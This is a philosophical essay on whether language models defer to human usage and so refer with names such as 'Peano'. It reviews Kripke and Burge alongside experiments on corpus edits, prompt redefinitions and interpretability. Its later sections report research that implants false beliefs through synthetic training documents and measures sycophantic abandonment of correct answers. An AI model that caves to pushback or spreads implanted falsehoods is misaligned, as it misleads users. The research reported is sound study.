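Kripke's point about what you *should* say is more controversial. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, most philosophers accept that meaningful words have conditions of correct use, so that "green" applies correctly to some things and not to others. But many deny that meaning by itself implies anything about what someone ought to do. One of them is Anandi Hattiangadi, who is also one of the sceptics about models' words.

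Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the argument to language models. The texts a model learns from are a finite history of use, like your past sums. Even if training gives the model a disposition that extends to new cases, they ask how we would know that the disposition was for plus and not quus. In their experiments, models added almost perfectly at the lengths in their training data, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers.

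### What a borrower's disposition has to do

Kripke argued against the idea that a speaker's dispositions determine what her words mean. The model's tracking disposition only has to connect the model to people's use of a name. People named Peano, and their use of "Peano" determines whom the name stands for, so the model's disposition does not have to.

This reply rebuts much of the argument. A model may be disposed to output falsehoods about Peano, but those falsehoods don't turn "Peano" into a name for whoever fits them, because the model's dispositions don't determine who bears the name. For the same reason, it doesn't matter that the model has no disposition at all regarding most facts about Peano. The reply also makes sense of the arithmetic results. If "+" in a model's output has borrowed its reference from human writing, a model that gives the wrong answer to a long sum has failed to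 add, rather than succeeded at some other calculation. Barman and colleagues mention that Kripke's own solution also relies on a community, whose practice of correction determines which answers count as right.

But the sceptic can ask the same question about the connection itself. Say that someone *quefers* to a source if she uses a name as the source does the first million times, and for her pet after that. If a model has used a name fewer than a million times, all its uses fit both queferring and deferring. Its disposition to track the source does not obviously rule out queferring, for the reasons Kripke gave: the disposition is finite, and it includes tendencies to depart from the source.

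The same sceptical argument applies to intentions. Luke has never considered his millionth use of "Peano" either, so one can ask what makes his intention an intention to defer and not to quefer. Boghossian points out that arguments of this kind work equally well against anything with content, whether a word or a thought. So Kripke's 1982 argument gives no reason to prefer an intention to a disposition, unless we treat intentions as basic and decline to explain them in other terms. Boghossian is inclined to treat the contents of thoughts that way, and Kripke, in his earlier lectures, took for granted the intention to keep the same reference.

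Treating intentions as basic explains why departing from source usage counts as a mistake, which a disposition alone does not. If you intend to go to the theatre on Wednesday and stay at home marking exams, you have failed to do what you intended, but a fragile glass that survives a fall has not failed at anything. Similarly, a speaker who intends to defer fails to do what she intended when she departs from the source, whereas a model's departure may show only that its disposition is more complicated than we thought.

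### A patient who accepts correction

An example in Burge's (1979) *Individualism and the mental* suggests how to describe deference without relying on an unexplained intention. A patient has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, such as that it is better to have than cancer of the liver, and also thinks he has it in his thigh. When his doctor corrects him, he is surprised, but he gives up his view and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

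The patient's reaction to the doctor's correction is good evidence of how he was using "arthritis" before. He could have said that he uses the word for something broader, and then there would have been no mistake to correct. Instead he lets the doctor's use decide whether he was right. On this view, deferring means being ready to accept correction, and a person can be ready without ever thinking about how he uses words.

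Burge then imagines the same patient in a different community. His body, experiences and dispositions are the same up to the moment he mentions his thigh, and so are the words he has heard and said. But doctors and dictionaries in this community also use "arthritis" for various ailments outside the joints, so the patient is not mistaken when he says the same thing there. His dispositions can't explain why he is mistaken in our community, since he has the same ones in both. The community's use sets the standard, and his readiness to accept correction at most explains why that standard applies to him.

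Burge adds that the patient would still have been wrong if he had died right after mentioning his fear, before anyone corrected him.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye find in Mandelkern and Linzen a less demanding idea they call "weak deference", on which a speaker defers to a community simply by having acquired a word through interaction with it. They object that Kripke required an intention. Weak deference seems too weak, because Kripke's aardvark owner also got "Napoleon" from other people, yet he would not accept that he is calling his pet by the wrong name. Requiring speakers to be ready to accept correction is stricter than weak deference but less strict than requiring an intention. Burge's patient would accept correction, which distinguishes him from the aardvark owner without any theory of intention.

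Still, readiness to accept correction is itself a disposition, and it can lead a speaker to accept a correction that is wrong. The patient would presumably have given up a true belief if a confused doctor had contradicted it. And someone who accepts correction from anyone who sounds confident is hardly deferring to the community.

### Ways to correct a model

The table compares the doctor's correction with the kinds that a language model can receive.

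| Correction | What detects the departure | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor's reply to the patient | The doctor | The patient's beliefs | Usually for good |
| Training | The training program, which compares outputs with texts | The model's weights | Until further training |
| An objection from a user | The user | The input for later answers | Until the conversation ends |
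| Looking up a source | The model, if it searches without a request | The input, and perhaps stored notes | As long as the conversation or the notes |

Training has the most lasting effect and, as the example of Peano's birthplace showed, moves the model toward whatever the text contains. But training requires nothing like the patient's readiness. Unlike the patient, who could have rejected what the doctor told him, a model in pre-training cannot reject a change to its weights, so it makes little sense to say that it accepts one.

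Correction by a user looks more like the patient's case. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton describes a user who asks what Paris is known for, gets an answer about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, and explains that he meant Paris, Texas. The model apologises and describes the Texan city. But the user is telling the model which Paris he meant, not that it has misused the name. Users can also lead a model away from ordinary usage. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), models adopted the meaning that a prompt gave a word in about 75 per cent of cases. A model that adopts whatever meaning its latest input gives a word is deferring to the user, who may not be deferring to anyone else.

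As Burge remarks, the patient could also have learned this from any dictionary. Some models can look things up too. anotherpanacea argues that a model with access to a database of legal cases becomes part of a larger system whose outputs the world can correct. Suppose an agent writing a medical summary finds that it has used "arthritis" for a pain in the thigh, searches a medical dictionary and changes its text without being told that anything was wrong. The ordinary use of the word then serves as a standard in the agent's own work, as well as causing its habits.

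### After the correcting has stopped

A model usually uses familiar names without looking anything up. It relies on its weights, which were fixed in training before anybody used the model. If everyone began to call Peano something else tomorrow, the weights would stay the same. The model has only a habit that earlier correction produced, and one may doubt that this habit still counts as a disposition to be corrected toward the source.

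People can be in a similar position. Suppose a woman learned her first teacher's name when she was five, emigrated soon afterwards, and has not heard it since. Sixty years later, she can still use the name to refer to her teacher. This fits Koch's view that a name, once learned, keeps its reference until the speaker forms a conflicting intention. If she applies the name to the headmaster in an old school photograph, she makes a mistake, even though nothing has corrected her use of it since she was a child.

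She would accept correction from a former classmate. Leighton stresses that a model's corrections, by contrast, don't last. A model that has just apologised for calling Sydney the capital of Australia may do it again in the next conversation, so on Leighton's view it never really revised anything. But suppose the woman now has severe amnesia and forgets everything within minutes. Her classmate corrects her, she thanks him, and the next day she gives the headmaster the teacher's name again. She has made the same mistake twice, so a use can be a mistake even if the speaker is unable to learn from it.

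The remaining problem is that the woman's use of the name is her own, whereas the model's habits may seem to belong to the process that trained it. But other people shaped much of the woman's vocabulary too. Her parents corrected her before she could have understood what a mistake was, and her words are still hers. Presumably they became hers as she began to use them for her own purposes and correct her own slips. By the same reasoning, a model with fixed weights has some claim to own its use of a name if it corrects its own text, for example by noticing that it wrote "Peano" instead of "Pascal" and changing it. It can do this without new training, just as the woman no longer needs her parents to correct her.

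Fixed weights matter more when source usage changes. In 2006 astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto. Someone who learned the word in 1990 and defers to astronomers will stop calling Pluto a planet when she hears about the change. A model trained only on texts from before 2006 continues the older usage, and by that usage it is arguably right. It can follow the newer usage only if its input reflects the change. Unlike training on existing texts, an intention to use "planet" however astronomers come to use it can cover usage that doesn't exist yet. Barman and colleagues similarly contrast a speaker, who is held to a rule by a continuing practice, with a model under test, which is judged only against a "frozen record" of judgements. The problem is smaller for names than for common nouns, because a name seldom changes its bearer.

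### Malfunctions and mistakes

Proper functions offer a way to explain how a departure goes wrong without settling who owns what. On an account like Millikan's, a use of "Peano" that doesn't help people communicate about Peano is a malfunction, whatever anyone intends. Such an account distinguishes what something does from what it is supposed to do, and we could not draw that distinction by appealing to a disposition.

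The name and the model may have different functions. When a model writes "Peano" for a proof trick, the name is not serving its function of referring to the mathematician. But if developers rewarded the model for correct proofs, and the shorthand helped it find them, the reward selected the model's weights partly because they produce the shorthand, so by that measure the model is working properly. If nothing corrects this use toward the ordinary one, it seems better to say that the word has acquired a new use than that the model keeps misusing the mathematician's name. A single "Peano" in a text about Pascal is a better candidate for a mistake, because the rest of the text shows that the name should have been "Pascal".

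One could instead let the designers' purposes decide what counts as a mistake. Leighton notes that philosophers who explain meaning by functions disagree about whether an artefact's design can replace a biological history. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* relies on design, which implies that ChatGPT malfunctions when it produces a falsehood. In 1982, Kripke discussed a similar answer for a machine that adds. He pointed out that the machine alone does not determine which of its outputs are malfunctions, because that depends on what its designer intended. Design can therefore supply a standard only by drawing on somebody's intention.

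The malfunction answer fits Koch's view that a model has no choice about continuing a practice. If he is right, a model's departure from the practice is a failure of its design to do what it was for, rather than a bad choice of the kind a person might make.

Other philosophers think that only an agent who can recognise a mistake can make one. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs*, argues that using words means following rules, which takes more than dispositions and regularities. A rule-follower must be responsible for what it does, and so able to learn from its mistakes when others point them out or punish them. Sambrotta denies that training meets this condition, because today's machines cannot appreciate punishment or reward and cannot suffer. This requirement is odd for names, since someone who feels nothing when people correct him can still get their names wrong.

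Leighton puts the requirement in terms of commitments. Models are *norm-sensitive*, because they adjust to the norms of language and respond to correction, but they are not *norm-responsible*, because they do not treat what they have said as binding on them. A responsible speaker who finds she has contradicted herself is under pressure to explain the difference or take something back. A model may defend an action in one conversation and its opposite in the next without that pressure. Leighton says that giving it a memory doesn't help if the stored text is only more input. Leighton also calls the gap conceptual and says that better training will not close it, which is hard to reconcile with limiting the claim to current systems. An agent that reread its notes, found two conflicting uses of "Peano" and made them consistent without being asked would be doing some of what Leighton says is missing.

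Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that no behaviour could show that a model is answerable, because being answerable is a position in a practice whose members can challenge and sanction one another. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might give artificial systems such a position. For now, only the people who receive a model's outputs enforce correctness. This makes it easy to say that a model has used "Peano" incorrectly, since readers can reject the use. But Fenoglio also holds that words have no meaning apart from people's uptake of them, which is implausible for semantic reference, since an unopened letter may already contain a false statement about Peano.

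Claudine Verheggen, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, develops an idea of Davidson's into a stricter condition. She argues that someone's words can have standards of correctness only if that person is aware that she might be mistaken, and that she can gain this awareness only by talking with another person about a world they share. This condition is hard to apply to reference borrowing because of small children. A two-year-old who calls the neighbours' cat by her own cat's name has made a mistake, though she may not yet have any idea that names can be wrong. Verheggen could reply that adults are bringing the child into a practice in which she will later correct herself and others. That is true, but the child's name for her own cat already refers to it. If children can borrow names before they are answerable for how they use them, someone can deny that models are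 answerable and still accept that the names in their outputs refer.

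## What behavioural tests show

Experimenters can change the usage a model learns from and check whether its own use of a name changes too, whether or not the model can be held responsible for that use. Three results can look like tracking. If texts start using "Peano" for Gödel and the model does the same, its use of the name has followed theirs. If it repeats a false story about Peano's birthplace, it has only taken up a claim about him. If it calls Peano "Gödel" because a user asked it to, it has followed an instruction. Only the first result is direct evidence of a disposition to track usage, but most published experiments test for one of the other two.

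### Changing what the model learns from

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, changed only the use of one word in a corpus. They worked with Olmo-3-7B, an open model with published training data. In the texts for a late stage of its pre-training, "Okay" opens 83 per cent of the machine-written examples of step-by-step reasoning. The researchers trained one copy of the model on ten billion tokens of these texts, and another on the same texts with "chicken" in place of "okay".

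They then gave both copies competition maths problems and started each answer with the word "Chicken". The first copy predicted that "Little" or "McN" would come next, and it solved 2.4 per cent of the problems. The second predicted a comma followed by "let" or "so", and it solved 37.2 per cent, about as many as when its answers began with "Okay". In other contexts, the second copy still used "chicken" for the bird or the food.

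The second copy had learned a new use of a word without losing the old use. It also still reasoned after "Okay" when the researchers supplied that word, probably because it had learned the association at an earlier stage. It stopped doing so only when a further edit put "Okay" at the start of questions. This is strong evidence that a model's use of a word varies with source usage. But "okay" doesn't stand for anything, and neither does "chicken" in its new position, so the experiment provides little evidence about reference.

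Words that stand for things have changed their use over the centuries. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on books from five periods between 1750 and 1940. The models mostly kept to the word senses of their own period. They also further trained Llama3-8B, a modern model, on the same books. After training on books from 1750 to 1820, Llama3-8B still ranked "pound" as the most likely completion of a sentence that needed the word's car-related sense. The model trained only on those books ranked it very low. So everything a model has learned from affects how it uses words, and a small later corpus may not displace an earlier one.

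*KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) makes a similar comparison with new words, testing whether 21 models could define recent Korean coinages. On average, the 13 commercial models correctly defined 35 per cent of the words that had appeared before their training data ended, but only 11 per cent of later ones. When the models were given one sentence containing the word, these figures rose to 52 and 31 per cent. The earlier words have had longer to spread, so the training date may not explain the whole gap. A model that can't define a word may also still borrow its reference, just as Luke could refer to Peano without being able to say who he was.

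The closest test of reference in this group uses invented names. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) introduced names such as "City 50337" in training data without identifying the cities, and found that models could work out from scattered evidence which city each name stood for, such as Paris for City 50337. But someone who thinks that names abbreviate descriptions would expect the same result, because Paris was both the city the experimenters had in mind and the city that fitted the evidence. To distinguish that view from one on which the name refers to the intended city, the training data would have to contain mistakes about Paris that made another city fit better.

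Other research changes what models accept as fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on one set of 40,000 synthetic documents at a time, each set built around a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. The model then relied on the claim in tasks that did not mention it, such as writing software for an oven. The training had a deep effect, but the model still used "cake" to refer to cakes. If anything, the result depends on "cake" keeping its reference, since otherwise the model would not have acquired a false belief, or something like one, about cakes.

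### Good sources and bad ones

A person who defers about a word usually defers to some people more than others. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) reports the classic experiment on whether models learn to do this. The experiment is old for the field, but it concerns names, unlike most later experiments.

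The researchers took 4,000 famous people and replaced many of their names with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on questions and answers about the people under their new names, and on definitions that linked each string to a person. Each definition began with one of two tags. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, and those with the second never did. In a second stage, the model learned new definitions with both tags, without answers to check them against. It then did better on questions about names whose new definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but clear over twenty runs.

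In a variant, the first tag was right 95 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent. The model adopted the first tag's occasional wrong definitions more than the second tag's occasional right ones. Its behaviour is rather like that of Luke, who follows his article even where it is mistaken.

The tags may not have worked as marks of a source, however. The second tag's definitions were always false in the main experiment, so the model might have learned to read that tag as "is not". The researchers find this reading insightful but not a full explanation. A later paper, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), instead explains the result as an inference about which source is reliable. When the researchers asked directly for the name of the person behind a string, the model did better with definitions that carried a completely new tag than with those that carried the reliable one. This finding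 fits neither reading well, and the researchers could not explain it.

Follow-up work gives limited support to the idea that models weigh their sources. Slocum and colleagues varied how credible their synthetic documents appeared, and this made little difference to how firmly the model adopted the false claims. This is consistent with the earlier result, because nothing in their training taught the model that apparent credibility predicted anything. But it suggests that ordinary pre-training had not taught the model to discount unreliable-looking text by much. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that models have trouble disregarding untrustworthy sources in a prompt when asked to. It points out that models seldom process several documents on one subject together during training, so they get little practice at comparing them.

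*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. When sources in a prompt disagreed about invented facts, models consistently preferred the more credible sources, but repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse that preference. A person who defers to a botanist about "beech" has no reason to change her mind because a neighbour repeats a false claim five times. These later studies all concern facts, so they don't show whether a source's reliability affects whose use of a *name* a model follows.

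### Renaming on request

In 2023 the usual worry was that models would keep using a word in its ordinary sense even after a prompt redefined it. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports on a competition to find tasks that larger models do worse on. In one of these tasks, Redefine, a prompt redefines π as 462 and the model has to give the first digit of π. Every series of models did better than chance at its smallest size, but over half did no better than chance at their largest. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) describes a similar failure in programming. After a line of code swapped the names of two standard Python functions, large models tended to keep using the names in the usual way.

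That problem has largely disappeared in the best models. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested current models on 1,244 items from the Redefine task. GPT-6-astra followed the new definition on 99.8 per cent of them, GPT-5.6-terra on 95 per cent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63 per cent. Without the definitions, the two GPT models went back to the ordinary meaning about 98 per cent of the time.

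A model that adopts a stated definition is mainly following an instruction. Still, the two figures together suggest that these models use words in their ordinary sense by default, as the weaker version of Koch's view requires, but not always.

A more informative test would check whether a model adopts a new meaning only when it has reason to. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* tested this by giving new meanings to 150 Mandarin nouns, so that the word for "programmer" might mean "apple". In one condition, the prompt told the model to ignore any newly created rule that changed a word's meaning, then stated such a rule. Seven of the nine models still used the new meaning in most of their translations.

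These models seem to have used the new meaning simply because it was in the prompt. They were neither obeying the user nor deferring to Mandarin speakers. GPT-5.5 did better, using the unwanted meaning 29 per cent of the time when it answered at once and never when it could reason first. It still used the new meanings almost without exception under the other instructions, so it was distinguishing between the requests. Reasoning had the opposite effect on two Qwen models, which then used the new meaning almost every time, whatever the instruction.

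The models were also less likely to use a new meaning when the prompt introduced it tentatively. The nine models together used the new meaning 75 per cent of the time when the prompt said that a word "means" something else, and 57 per cent when it said "may mean". With the tentative wording, they also relied more on whether the rest of the sentence fitted the new meaning. A careful listener would react in much the same way to a speaker who sounded unsure.

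### When the prompt and the training disagree

A model can give the answer a new definition requires while the old use still affects it. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured this with a method based on the Stroop test, in which people are slow to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" is in blue. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a related word. A control prompt defines a more neutral word, such as "class", as "forest". In both cases, the score compares the probability of "forest" with that of "hospital", which is what "doctor" would normally suggest:

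S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital).

For one small model, S was about 16.8 with "class" and 8.0 with "doctor". S is a natural logarithm, so "forest" was about 19 million times as probable as "hospital" in the first case and 3,000 times as probable in the second. The model would almost certainly have answered correctly either way, but the ordinary use of "doctor" had greatly reduced the new use's advantage. The average effect was in the same direction in all 11 models tested. For most kinds of redefinition, it was larger where the word's usual association was stronger.

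People also show this kind of interference, so it does not count against deference. The interference is good evidence that the disposition from training persists while the model follows another rule. It doesn't show whether the word has kept its old reference, since a person who reads "red" before saying "blue" has not called anything red.

*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) tests a conflict between what a prompt states about a word and how the prompt uses it. The researchers told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and had it complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and grey. Across 870 such word pairs, the redefinition raised the average probability of the substitute word (here "letter") from zero to 59 per cent. When the researchers inserted one ordinary sentence, such as "The mouse eats crumbs",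 between the rule and the test, the preference switched back to "mouse". Without the rule, such a sentence had hardly any effect.

A single example of use could outweigh an explicit instruction, so this model was not simply obeying. It makes sense that a disposition to track usage would work like this, because how people use a word is usually better evidence of its meaning than what they say about it, and pre-training consists almost entirely of examples of use. But someone who had agreed to use "letter" for mice would probably not have dropped the agreement because of one stray remark about a mouse.

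A document's usage may also conflict with a model's training without any mention of the conflict in the prompt. In one of Wu and Xiao's examples, a contract defines "Trademarks" as the names in an attached list, and a later clause requires a distributor to report any misuse of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6-terra was asked whether the clause covers a similar name that isn't on the list. It answered wrongly when given only the clause, and correctly when also given the definition.

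Another experiment tested models on an invented workplace vocabulary. Without definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash made mistakes on 44 per cent of questions about familiar words with new meanings, 25 per cent of those about invented words, and 15 per cent of those about words with their usual meanings. Its overall accuracy was 70 per cent without definitions, 71 per cent when it wrote its own definitions first, and 97 per cent when it had the source's definitions.

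Like Luke's mistake about Peano, these mistakes need not change what the word stands for. If a model copied the clause into a summary, its "Trademarks" could still have the contract's meaning. The model also gave little sign of needing a definition, which counts more against deference than the mistakes do. For the redefined familiar words, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its mistakes from its correct answers. A reader who meant to use the contract's terms as the contract does would want to know that the capitalised "Trademarks" had a definition somewhere.

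*Task Matters* (2025), which studied conflicts over facts, found that a conflict between the prompt and what a model has learned makes a large difference in tasks that need a lot of knowledge, but little difference in tasks that need little. The rate at which a model follows the prompt in any such test therefore depends on the task, and should not be read as a fixed measure of how far the model defers.

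### Accepting correction and agreeing with everyone

Burge's patient would not have been deferring to the community if he had accepted correction from just anyone. Deferring also means keeping one's use of a word when it already matches the community's.

Tests of correction should therefore report two rates, as Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, does. Lee gave small open models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer, right or wrong, that the user didn't think it was right and asked whether the model was sure. Let *a* be the share of questions the model got right at first, *k* the share of those right answers it then abandoned, and *c* the share of wrong answers it repaired. The change in accuracy is

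(1 − a)c − ak.

With room for a long reply, Qwen3-4B initially answered 66 per cent of questions correctly. When challenged, it corrected 43.2 per cent of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6 per cent of its right ones, which raised its accuracy by about 5.7 percentage points (0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 ≈ 0.057). With room for only a short reply, it corrected 12 per cent of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell slightly. Polite agreement was a poor predictor of whether a model would change its answer. OLMo-2 7B opened 80 per cent of its long replies with a concession but abandoned only a fifth of its right answers.

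Qwen3-4B did better than a model that agreed with everyone, which would have had high values of both *c* and *k*. But it was not deferring, because the challenge contained no information about the right answer and the model improved by working through the question again. A test of deference needs cases in which the model can't find the answer by itself and has to depend on who is correcting it.

Lee's questions came from school and university exams. The closest test concerning words is *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), which gave models falsified definitions of technical terms. Every model accepted 69 of these definitions, most of which had lost or changed part of their structure. Claude Opus 4.6 approved one definition with a missing element, although its reasoning put that element back. A person who knows a term well can also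 overlook a gap in its definition. The model had accepted a false statement about the word, but the reasoning suggests that its use of the word had not changed. Counting how often models accept bad definitions may therefore exaggerate how easily a bad source could change their usage.

How firmly a model holds a claim depends partly on how it acquired the claim. Slocum and colleagues had a second model argue for four turns against falsehoods they had implanted in the first. The first model usually kept the falsehoods it had learned from training on documents, and often tried to persuade the second model of them. It often abandoned those it had been given only in a prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that special training could make models rely more on facts given in a prompt, but the effect still survived push-back less well than that of training on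 documents. Since the implanted claims were false, the models that kept them were rejecting true corrections. This stability helps anyone who, like Koch, wants training to preserve a use after the learning is over, but not anyone who wants the model to accept correction from better sources.

Models may also correct people unclearly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that they tend to surround a correction with agreement and hedging, which can hide it from the user. A transcript that seems to show a model giving in may therefore contain a correction that a researcher who scores only the first sentence will miss.

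Researchers also have not settled which stage of training makes models give in. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews some studies in which models fresh from pre-training already side with the user, and others in which they hardly do so until post-training. It attributes part of the disagreement to different ways of measuring. If the tendency comes mostly from post-training, it is a later addition to the tracking disposition. If it comes from pre-training, the process that ties a model's words to its corpus may also tie them to whoever is speaking.

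### One name, two bearers

None of these studies changes whom a name stands for and then varies who corrects the change. An experiment that did so could use two invented women, an engineer and a botanist. Every text about either woman would give her a register number, 417 for the engineer and 902 for the botanist, and these numbers would never change. It could go as follows:

1. Train a model on reports from two newspapers about hundreds of other invented people. Later records nearly always confirm the *Courier*'s use of names, but confirm the *Herald*'s only half the time. The *Herald* must not always be wrong, or its title might come to mean "not".
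2. Add reports from both papers in which "Tarrow" is the engineer's name. In one version of the corpus, switch the name to the botanist in a third of these reports. Leave all the facts about 417 and 902 as they were.
3. Introduce a correction stating which woman is called Tarrow. In some runs it restores the majority use, and in others it supports the switch. Sometimes the *Courier* prints it, sometimes the *Herald*, and sometimes the *Herald* prints it ten times against a single opposing notice in the *Courier*. Some models get the correction in further training, and others come across it in a file during a task.
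4. Ask for Tarrow's register number, and ask what 417 does for a living. Then have the model write a long report from its own earlier notes, some of which use the name for the wrong woman.

The two questions in the last step test whether the model has changed what the name refers to or has mixed up facts about the engineer. In the first case, it will give 902 as Tarrow's number and still describe 417 as an engineer. In the second, its answer about 417 will change too. The notes test whether the model corrects its own use of the name without being asked. The aardvark's owner would have no reason to make such a correction, having meant to start a new use.

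| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training does the intention's work | The model uses "Tarrow" as the texts it is continuing do, and further training on a correction shifts that use | A blend of the two women, even when the context clearly favours one |
| The disposition is an intention | The model also gives the *Courier*'s correction more weight, and repairs its notes without a request | Equal movement for either paper, or repairs only on request |
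| Copying or proper function is enough | The model's use varies with the corpus, and it may ignore corrections altogether | A use of the name that does not depend on the corpus |
| The model tracks only word patterns | Frequency and neighbouring words decide the matter, so ten notices in the *Herald* beat one in the *Courier* | One *Courier* notice beating ten, even in unfamiliar wording |

The experiment would be best at separating the first two positions, because they imply different behaviour from the model. It would be less useful for separating Koch from those who think copying is enough, since both expect much the same behaviour and differ over whether a failure to respond to correction would matter. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could also accept a result in favour of the *Courier*, since a newspaper's title is one more word that a model can associate with others. The result would be harder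 for them to explain if the correction named only an editor, and the model had to learn from a separate document which paper she worked for. Even then, they could say that the model had learned a more complicated pattern.

Existing work with tagged definitions makes a small preference for the *Courier* likely, and work on repetition suggests that ten notices in the *Herald* might overcome it. There is much less evidence about the repair of notes, which matters most to the claim that the model has an intention.

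Nobody appears to have run the whole experiment. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) comes closest to the second step. It describes 2,000 invented people, gives 1,000 of them a second biography that contradicts the first, and trains a model on the result. But the two biographies disagree about facts such as the same person's university or employer, so each name still refers to one person. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used both good and bad sources, but each of their strings had only one definition, and no source corrected another.

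## What the inside of the model shows

If the model in the Tarrow experiment gives the botanist's register number after the correction, its "Tarrow" may now stand for the botanist, or the model may only have learned to put a different number after that string. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge a similar uncertainty about their own results. A model that completes a sentence about a tiny grey animal with "letter" may be interpreting "letter" as a word for mice, or it may just be more likely to produce that word there. More tests of behaviour would be of limited help, because both explanations can predict the same words.

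Looking inside the model could help if researchers found a state for a name such as "Peano" that was specific to the mathematician and shared by different mentions of him. The state would also have to come from texts about him and cause the model's later uses of his name. It should have been different if those texts had used the name for somebody else. No single experiment appears to show all this for one name, but there is some evidence on each part.

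### A state for each bearer

Researchers often read a model's internal state with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from that state, such as who a name refers to. To find out whether the model uses that information, they have to alter the state.

It is hard to know what to alter, because a state is a list of thousands of numbers and each number helps represent many things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that breaks the state x into simpler parts:

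x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each a measures how active that feature is. Training keeps almost all the a's at zero for any one state, so people can often tell what the few active features respond to. Researchers can then strengthen a feature by adding more of its direction to x.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method on Google's Gemma 2 models. They counted a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active almost only on known names, such as "Michael Jordan", and another almost only on unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan". When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smaller model's chat version, it refused to answer almost all of their questions,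 including one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

These features affect the model's behavior. They come from pre-training, since the researchers found them in the model before its chat training. But the same feature is active for both LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", so it can't be what makes a name refer to one bearer rather than another.

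A feature that detects unknown names also may not make the model cautious about them. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separated invented names from real ones. Yet when asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model had a probability of about 99 per cent of beginning its answer with "Nor". If anything, the direction made refusal less likely.

There is more specific evidence in Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for single neurons tied to one person, place or thing, which they call entity cells. A neuron here detects one pattern in the model's state and adds a fixed vector to the state in response. The researchers gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and scored every neuron by

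(average activity)² / (standard deviation of activity),

where activity is measured against the neuron's usual level. A high score means that the neuron responds to the name strongly and steadily, whatever the prompt asks about. They took the top neuron for each of 200 popular entities.

In 131 of the 200 cases in Qwen2.5-7B, reversing a cell's activity impaired recall of its entity without disrupting the model generally. Reversing Barack Obama's cell lowered a measure of recall for Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while the same measure for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. In a second test, the researchers replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X an average entity's state, and switched on one entity's cell. On questions the model could answer when the name was present, a correct answer was then among its five most likely next tokens 63 per cent of the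 time. With the average state alone, or with another entity's cell, the figure was about 2 per cent.

Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" activated the same cell, and the names of Paris in several languages also shared a cell, so a cell does not depend on one exact string. Instruction training left the cells almost unchanged, but the effects were much weaker in other families of models. The researchers also chose the best injection strength for each entity, which probably raised the 63 per cent figure somewhat.

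The published list of cells raises a bigger doubt about whether they are specific to one bearer of a name. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same cell, which passed the suppression test for both. Troy and Helen of Troy also share one. The researchers measured activity at the last token of each name, so these cells may respond to the word "Madrid" or "Troy" rather than to a particular bearer. Nearly all the cells are in the model's first six layers. Sakata and colleagues, who used other models, found that the bearers of a shared name separated most clearly a little later, around the sixth to eighth layer of Llama-2 7B. An entity cell may therefore respond before the model has used the context to identify the bearer.

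Sakata and colleagues also tested the converse problem, in which one bearer has several names. Their five models scored between 0.66 and 0.8 out of 1 at grouping mentions of the same bearer, and did worse when the names had few letters in common. Llama-2 7B scored 0.5 for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés.

### Does the state explain why the model uses the name?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye require a speaker's concept to combine with her other concepts and to explain what she says. Entity cells go some way toward meeting the first requirement, since the Obama cell and a question about a spouse together lead to the right answer. The second requires Lucy's concept of Peano to explain why she *says* "Peano". These experiments don't test that, because the question already contains the name or an X in its place. A closer test would be to ask the model who became president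 after George W. Bush while suppressing its state for Obama, and check whether it still produces his name.

Rhee discusses an intervention that comes closer to this. When researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model wrote about the bridge in all sorts of contexts. Rhee calls the feature "a machine-internal handle on an entity-like profile" and takes it as the kind of evidence we should expect if models have derivative reference. The intervention shows that a state tied to one thing can cause a model to write about that thing. But we learn little about how the model ordinarily uses the name from seeing it bring up the bridge unprompted, so suppressing the feature would be the better test.

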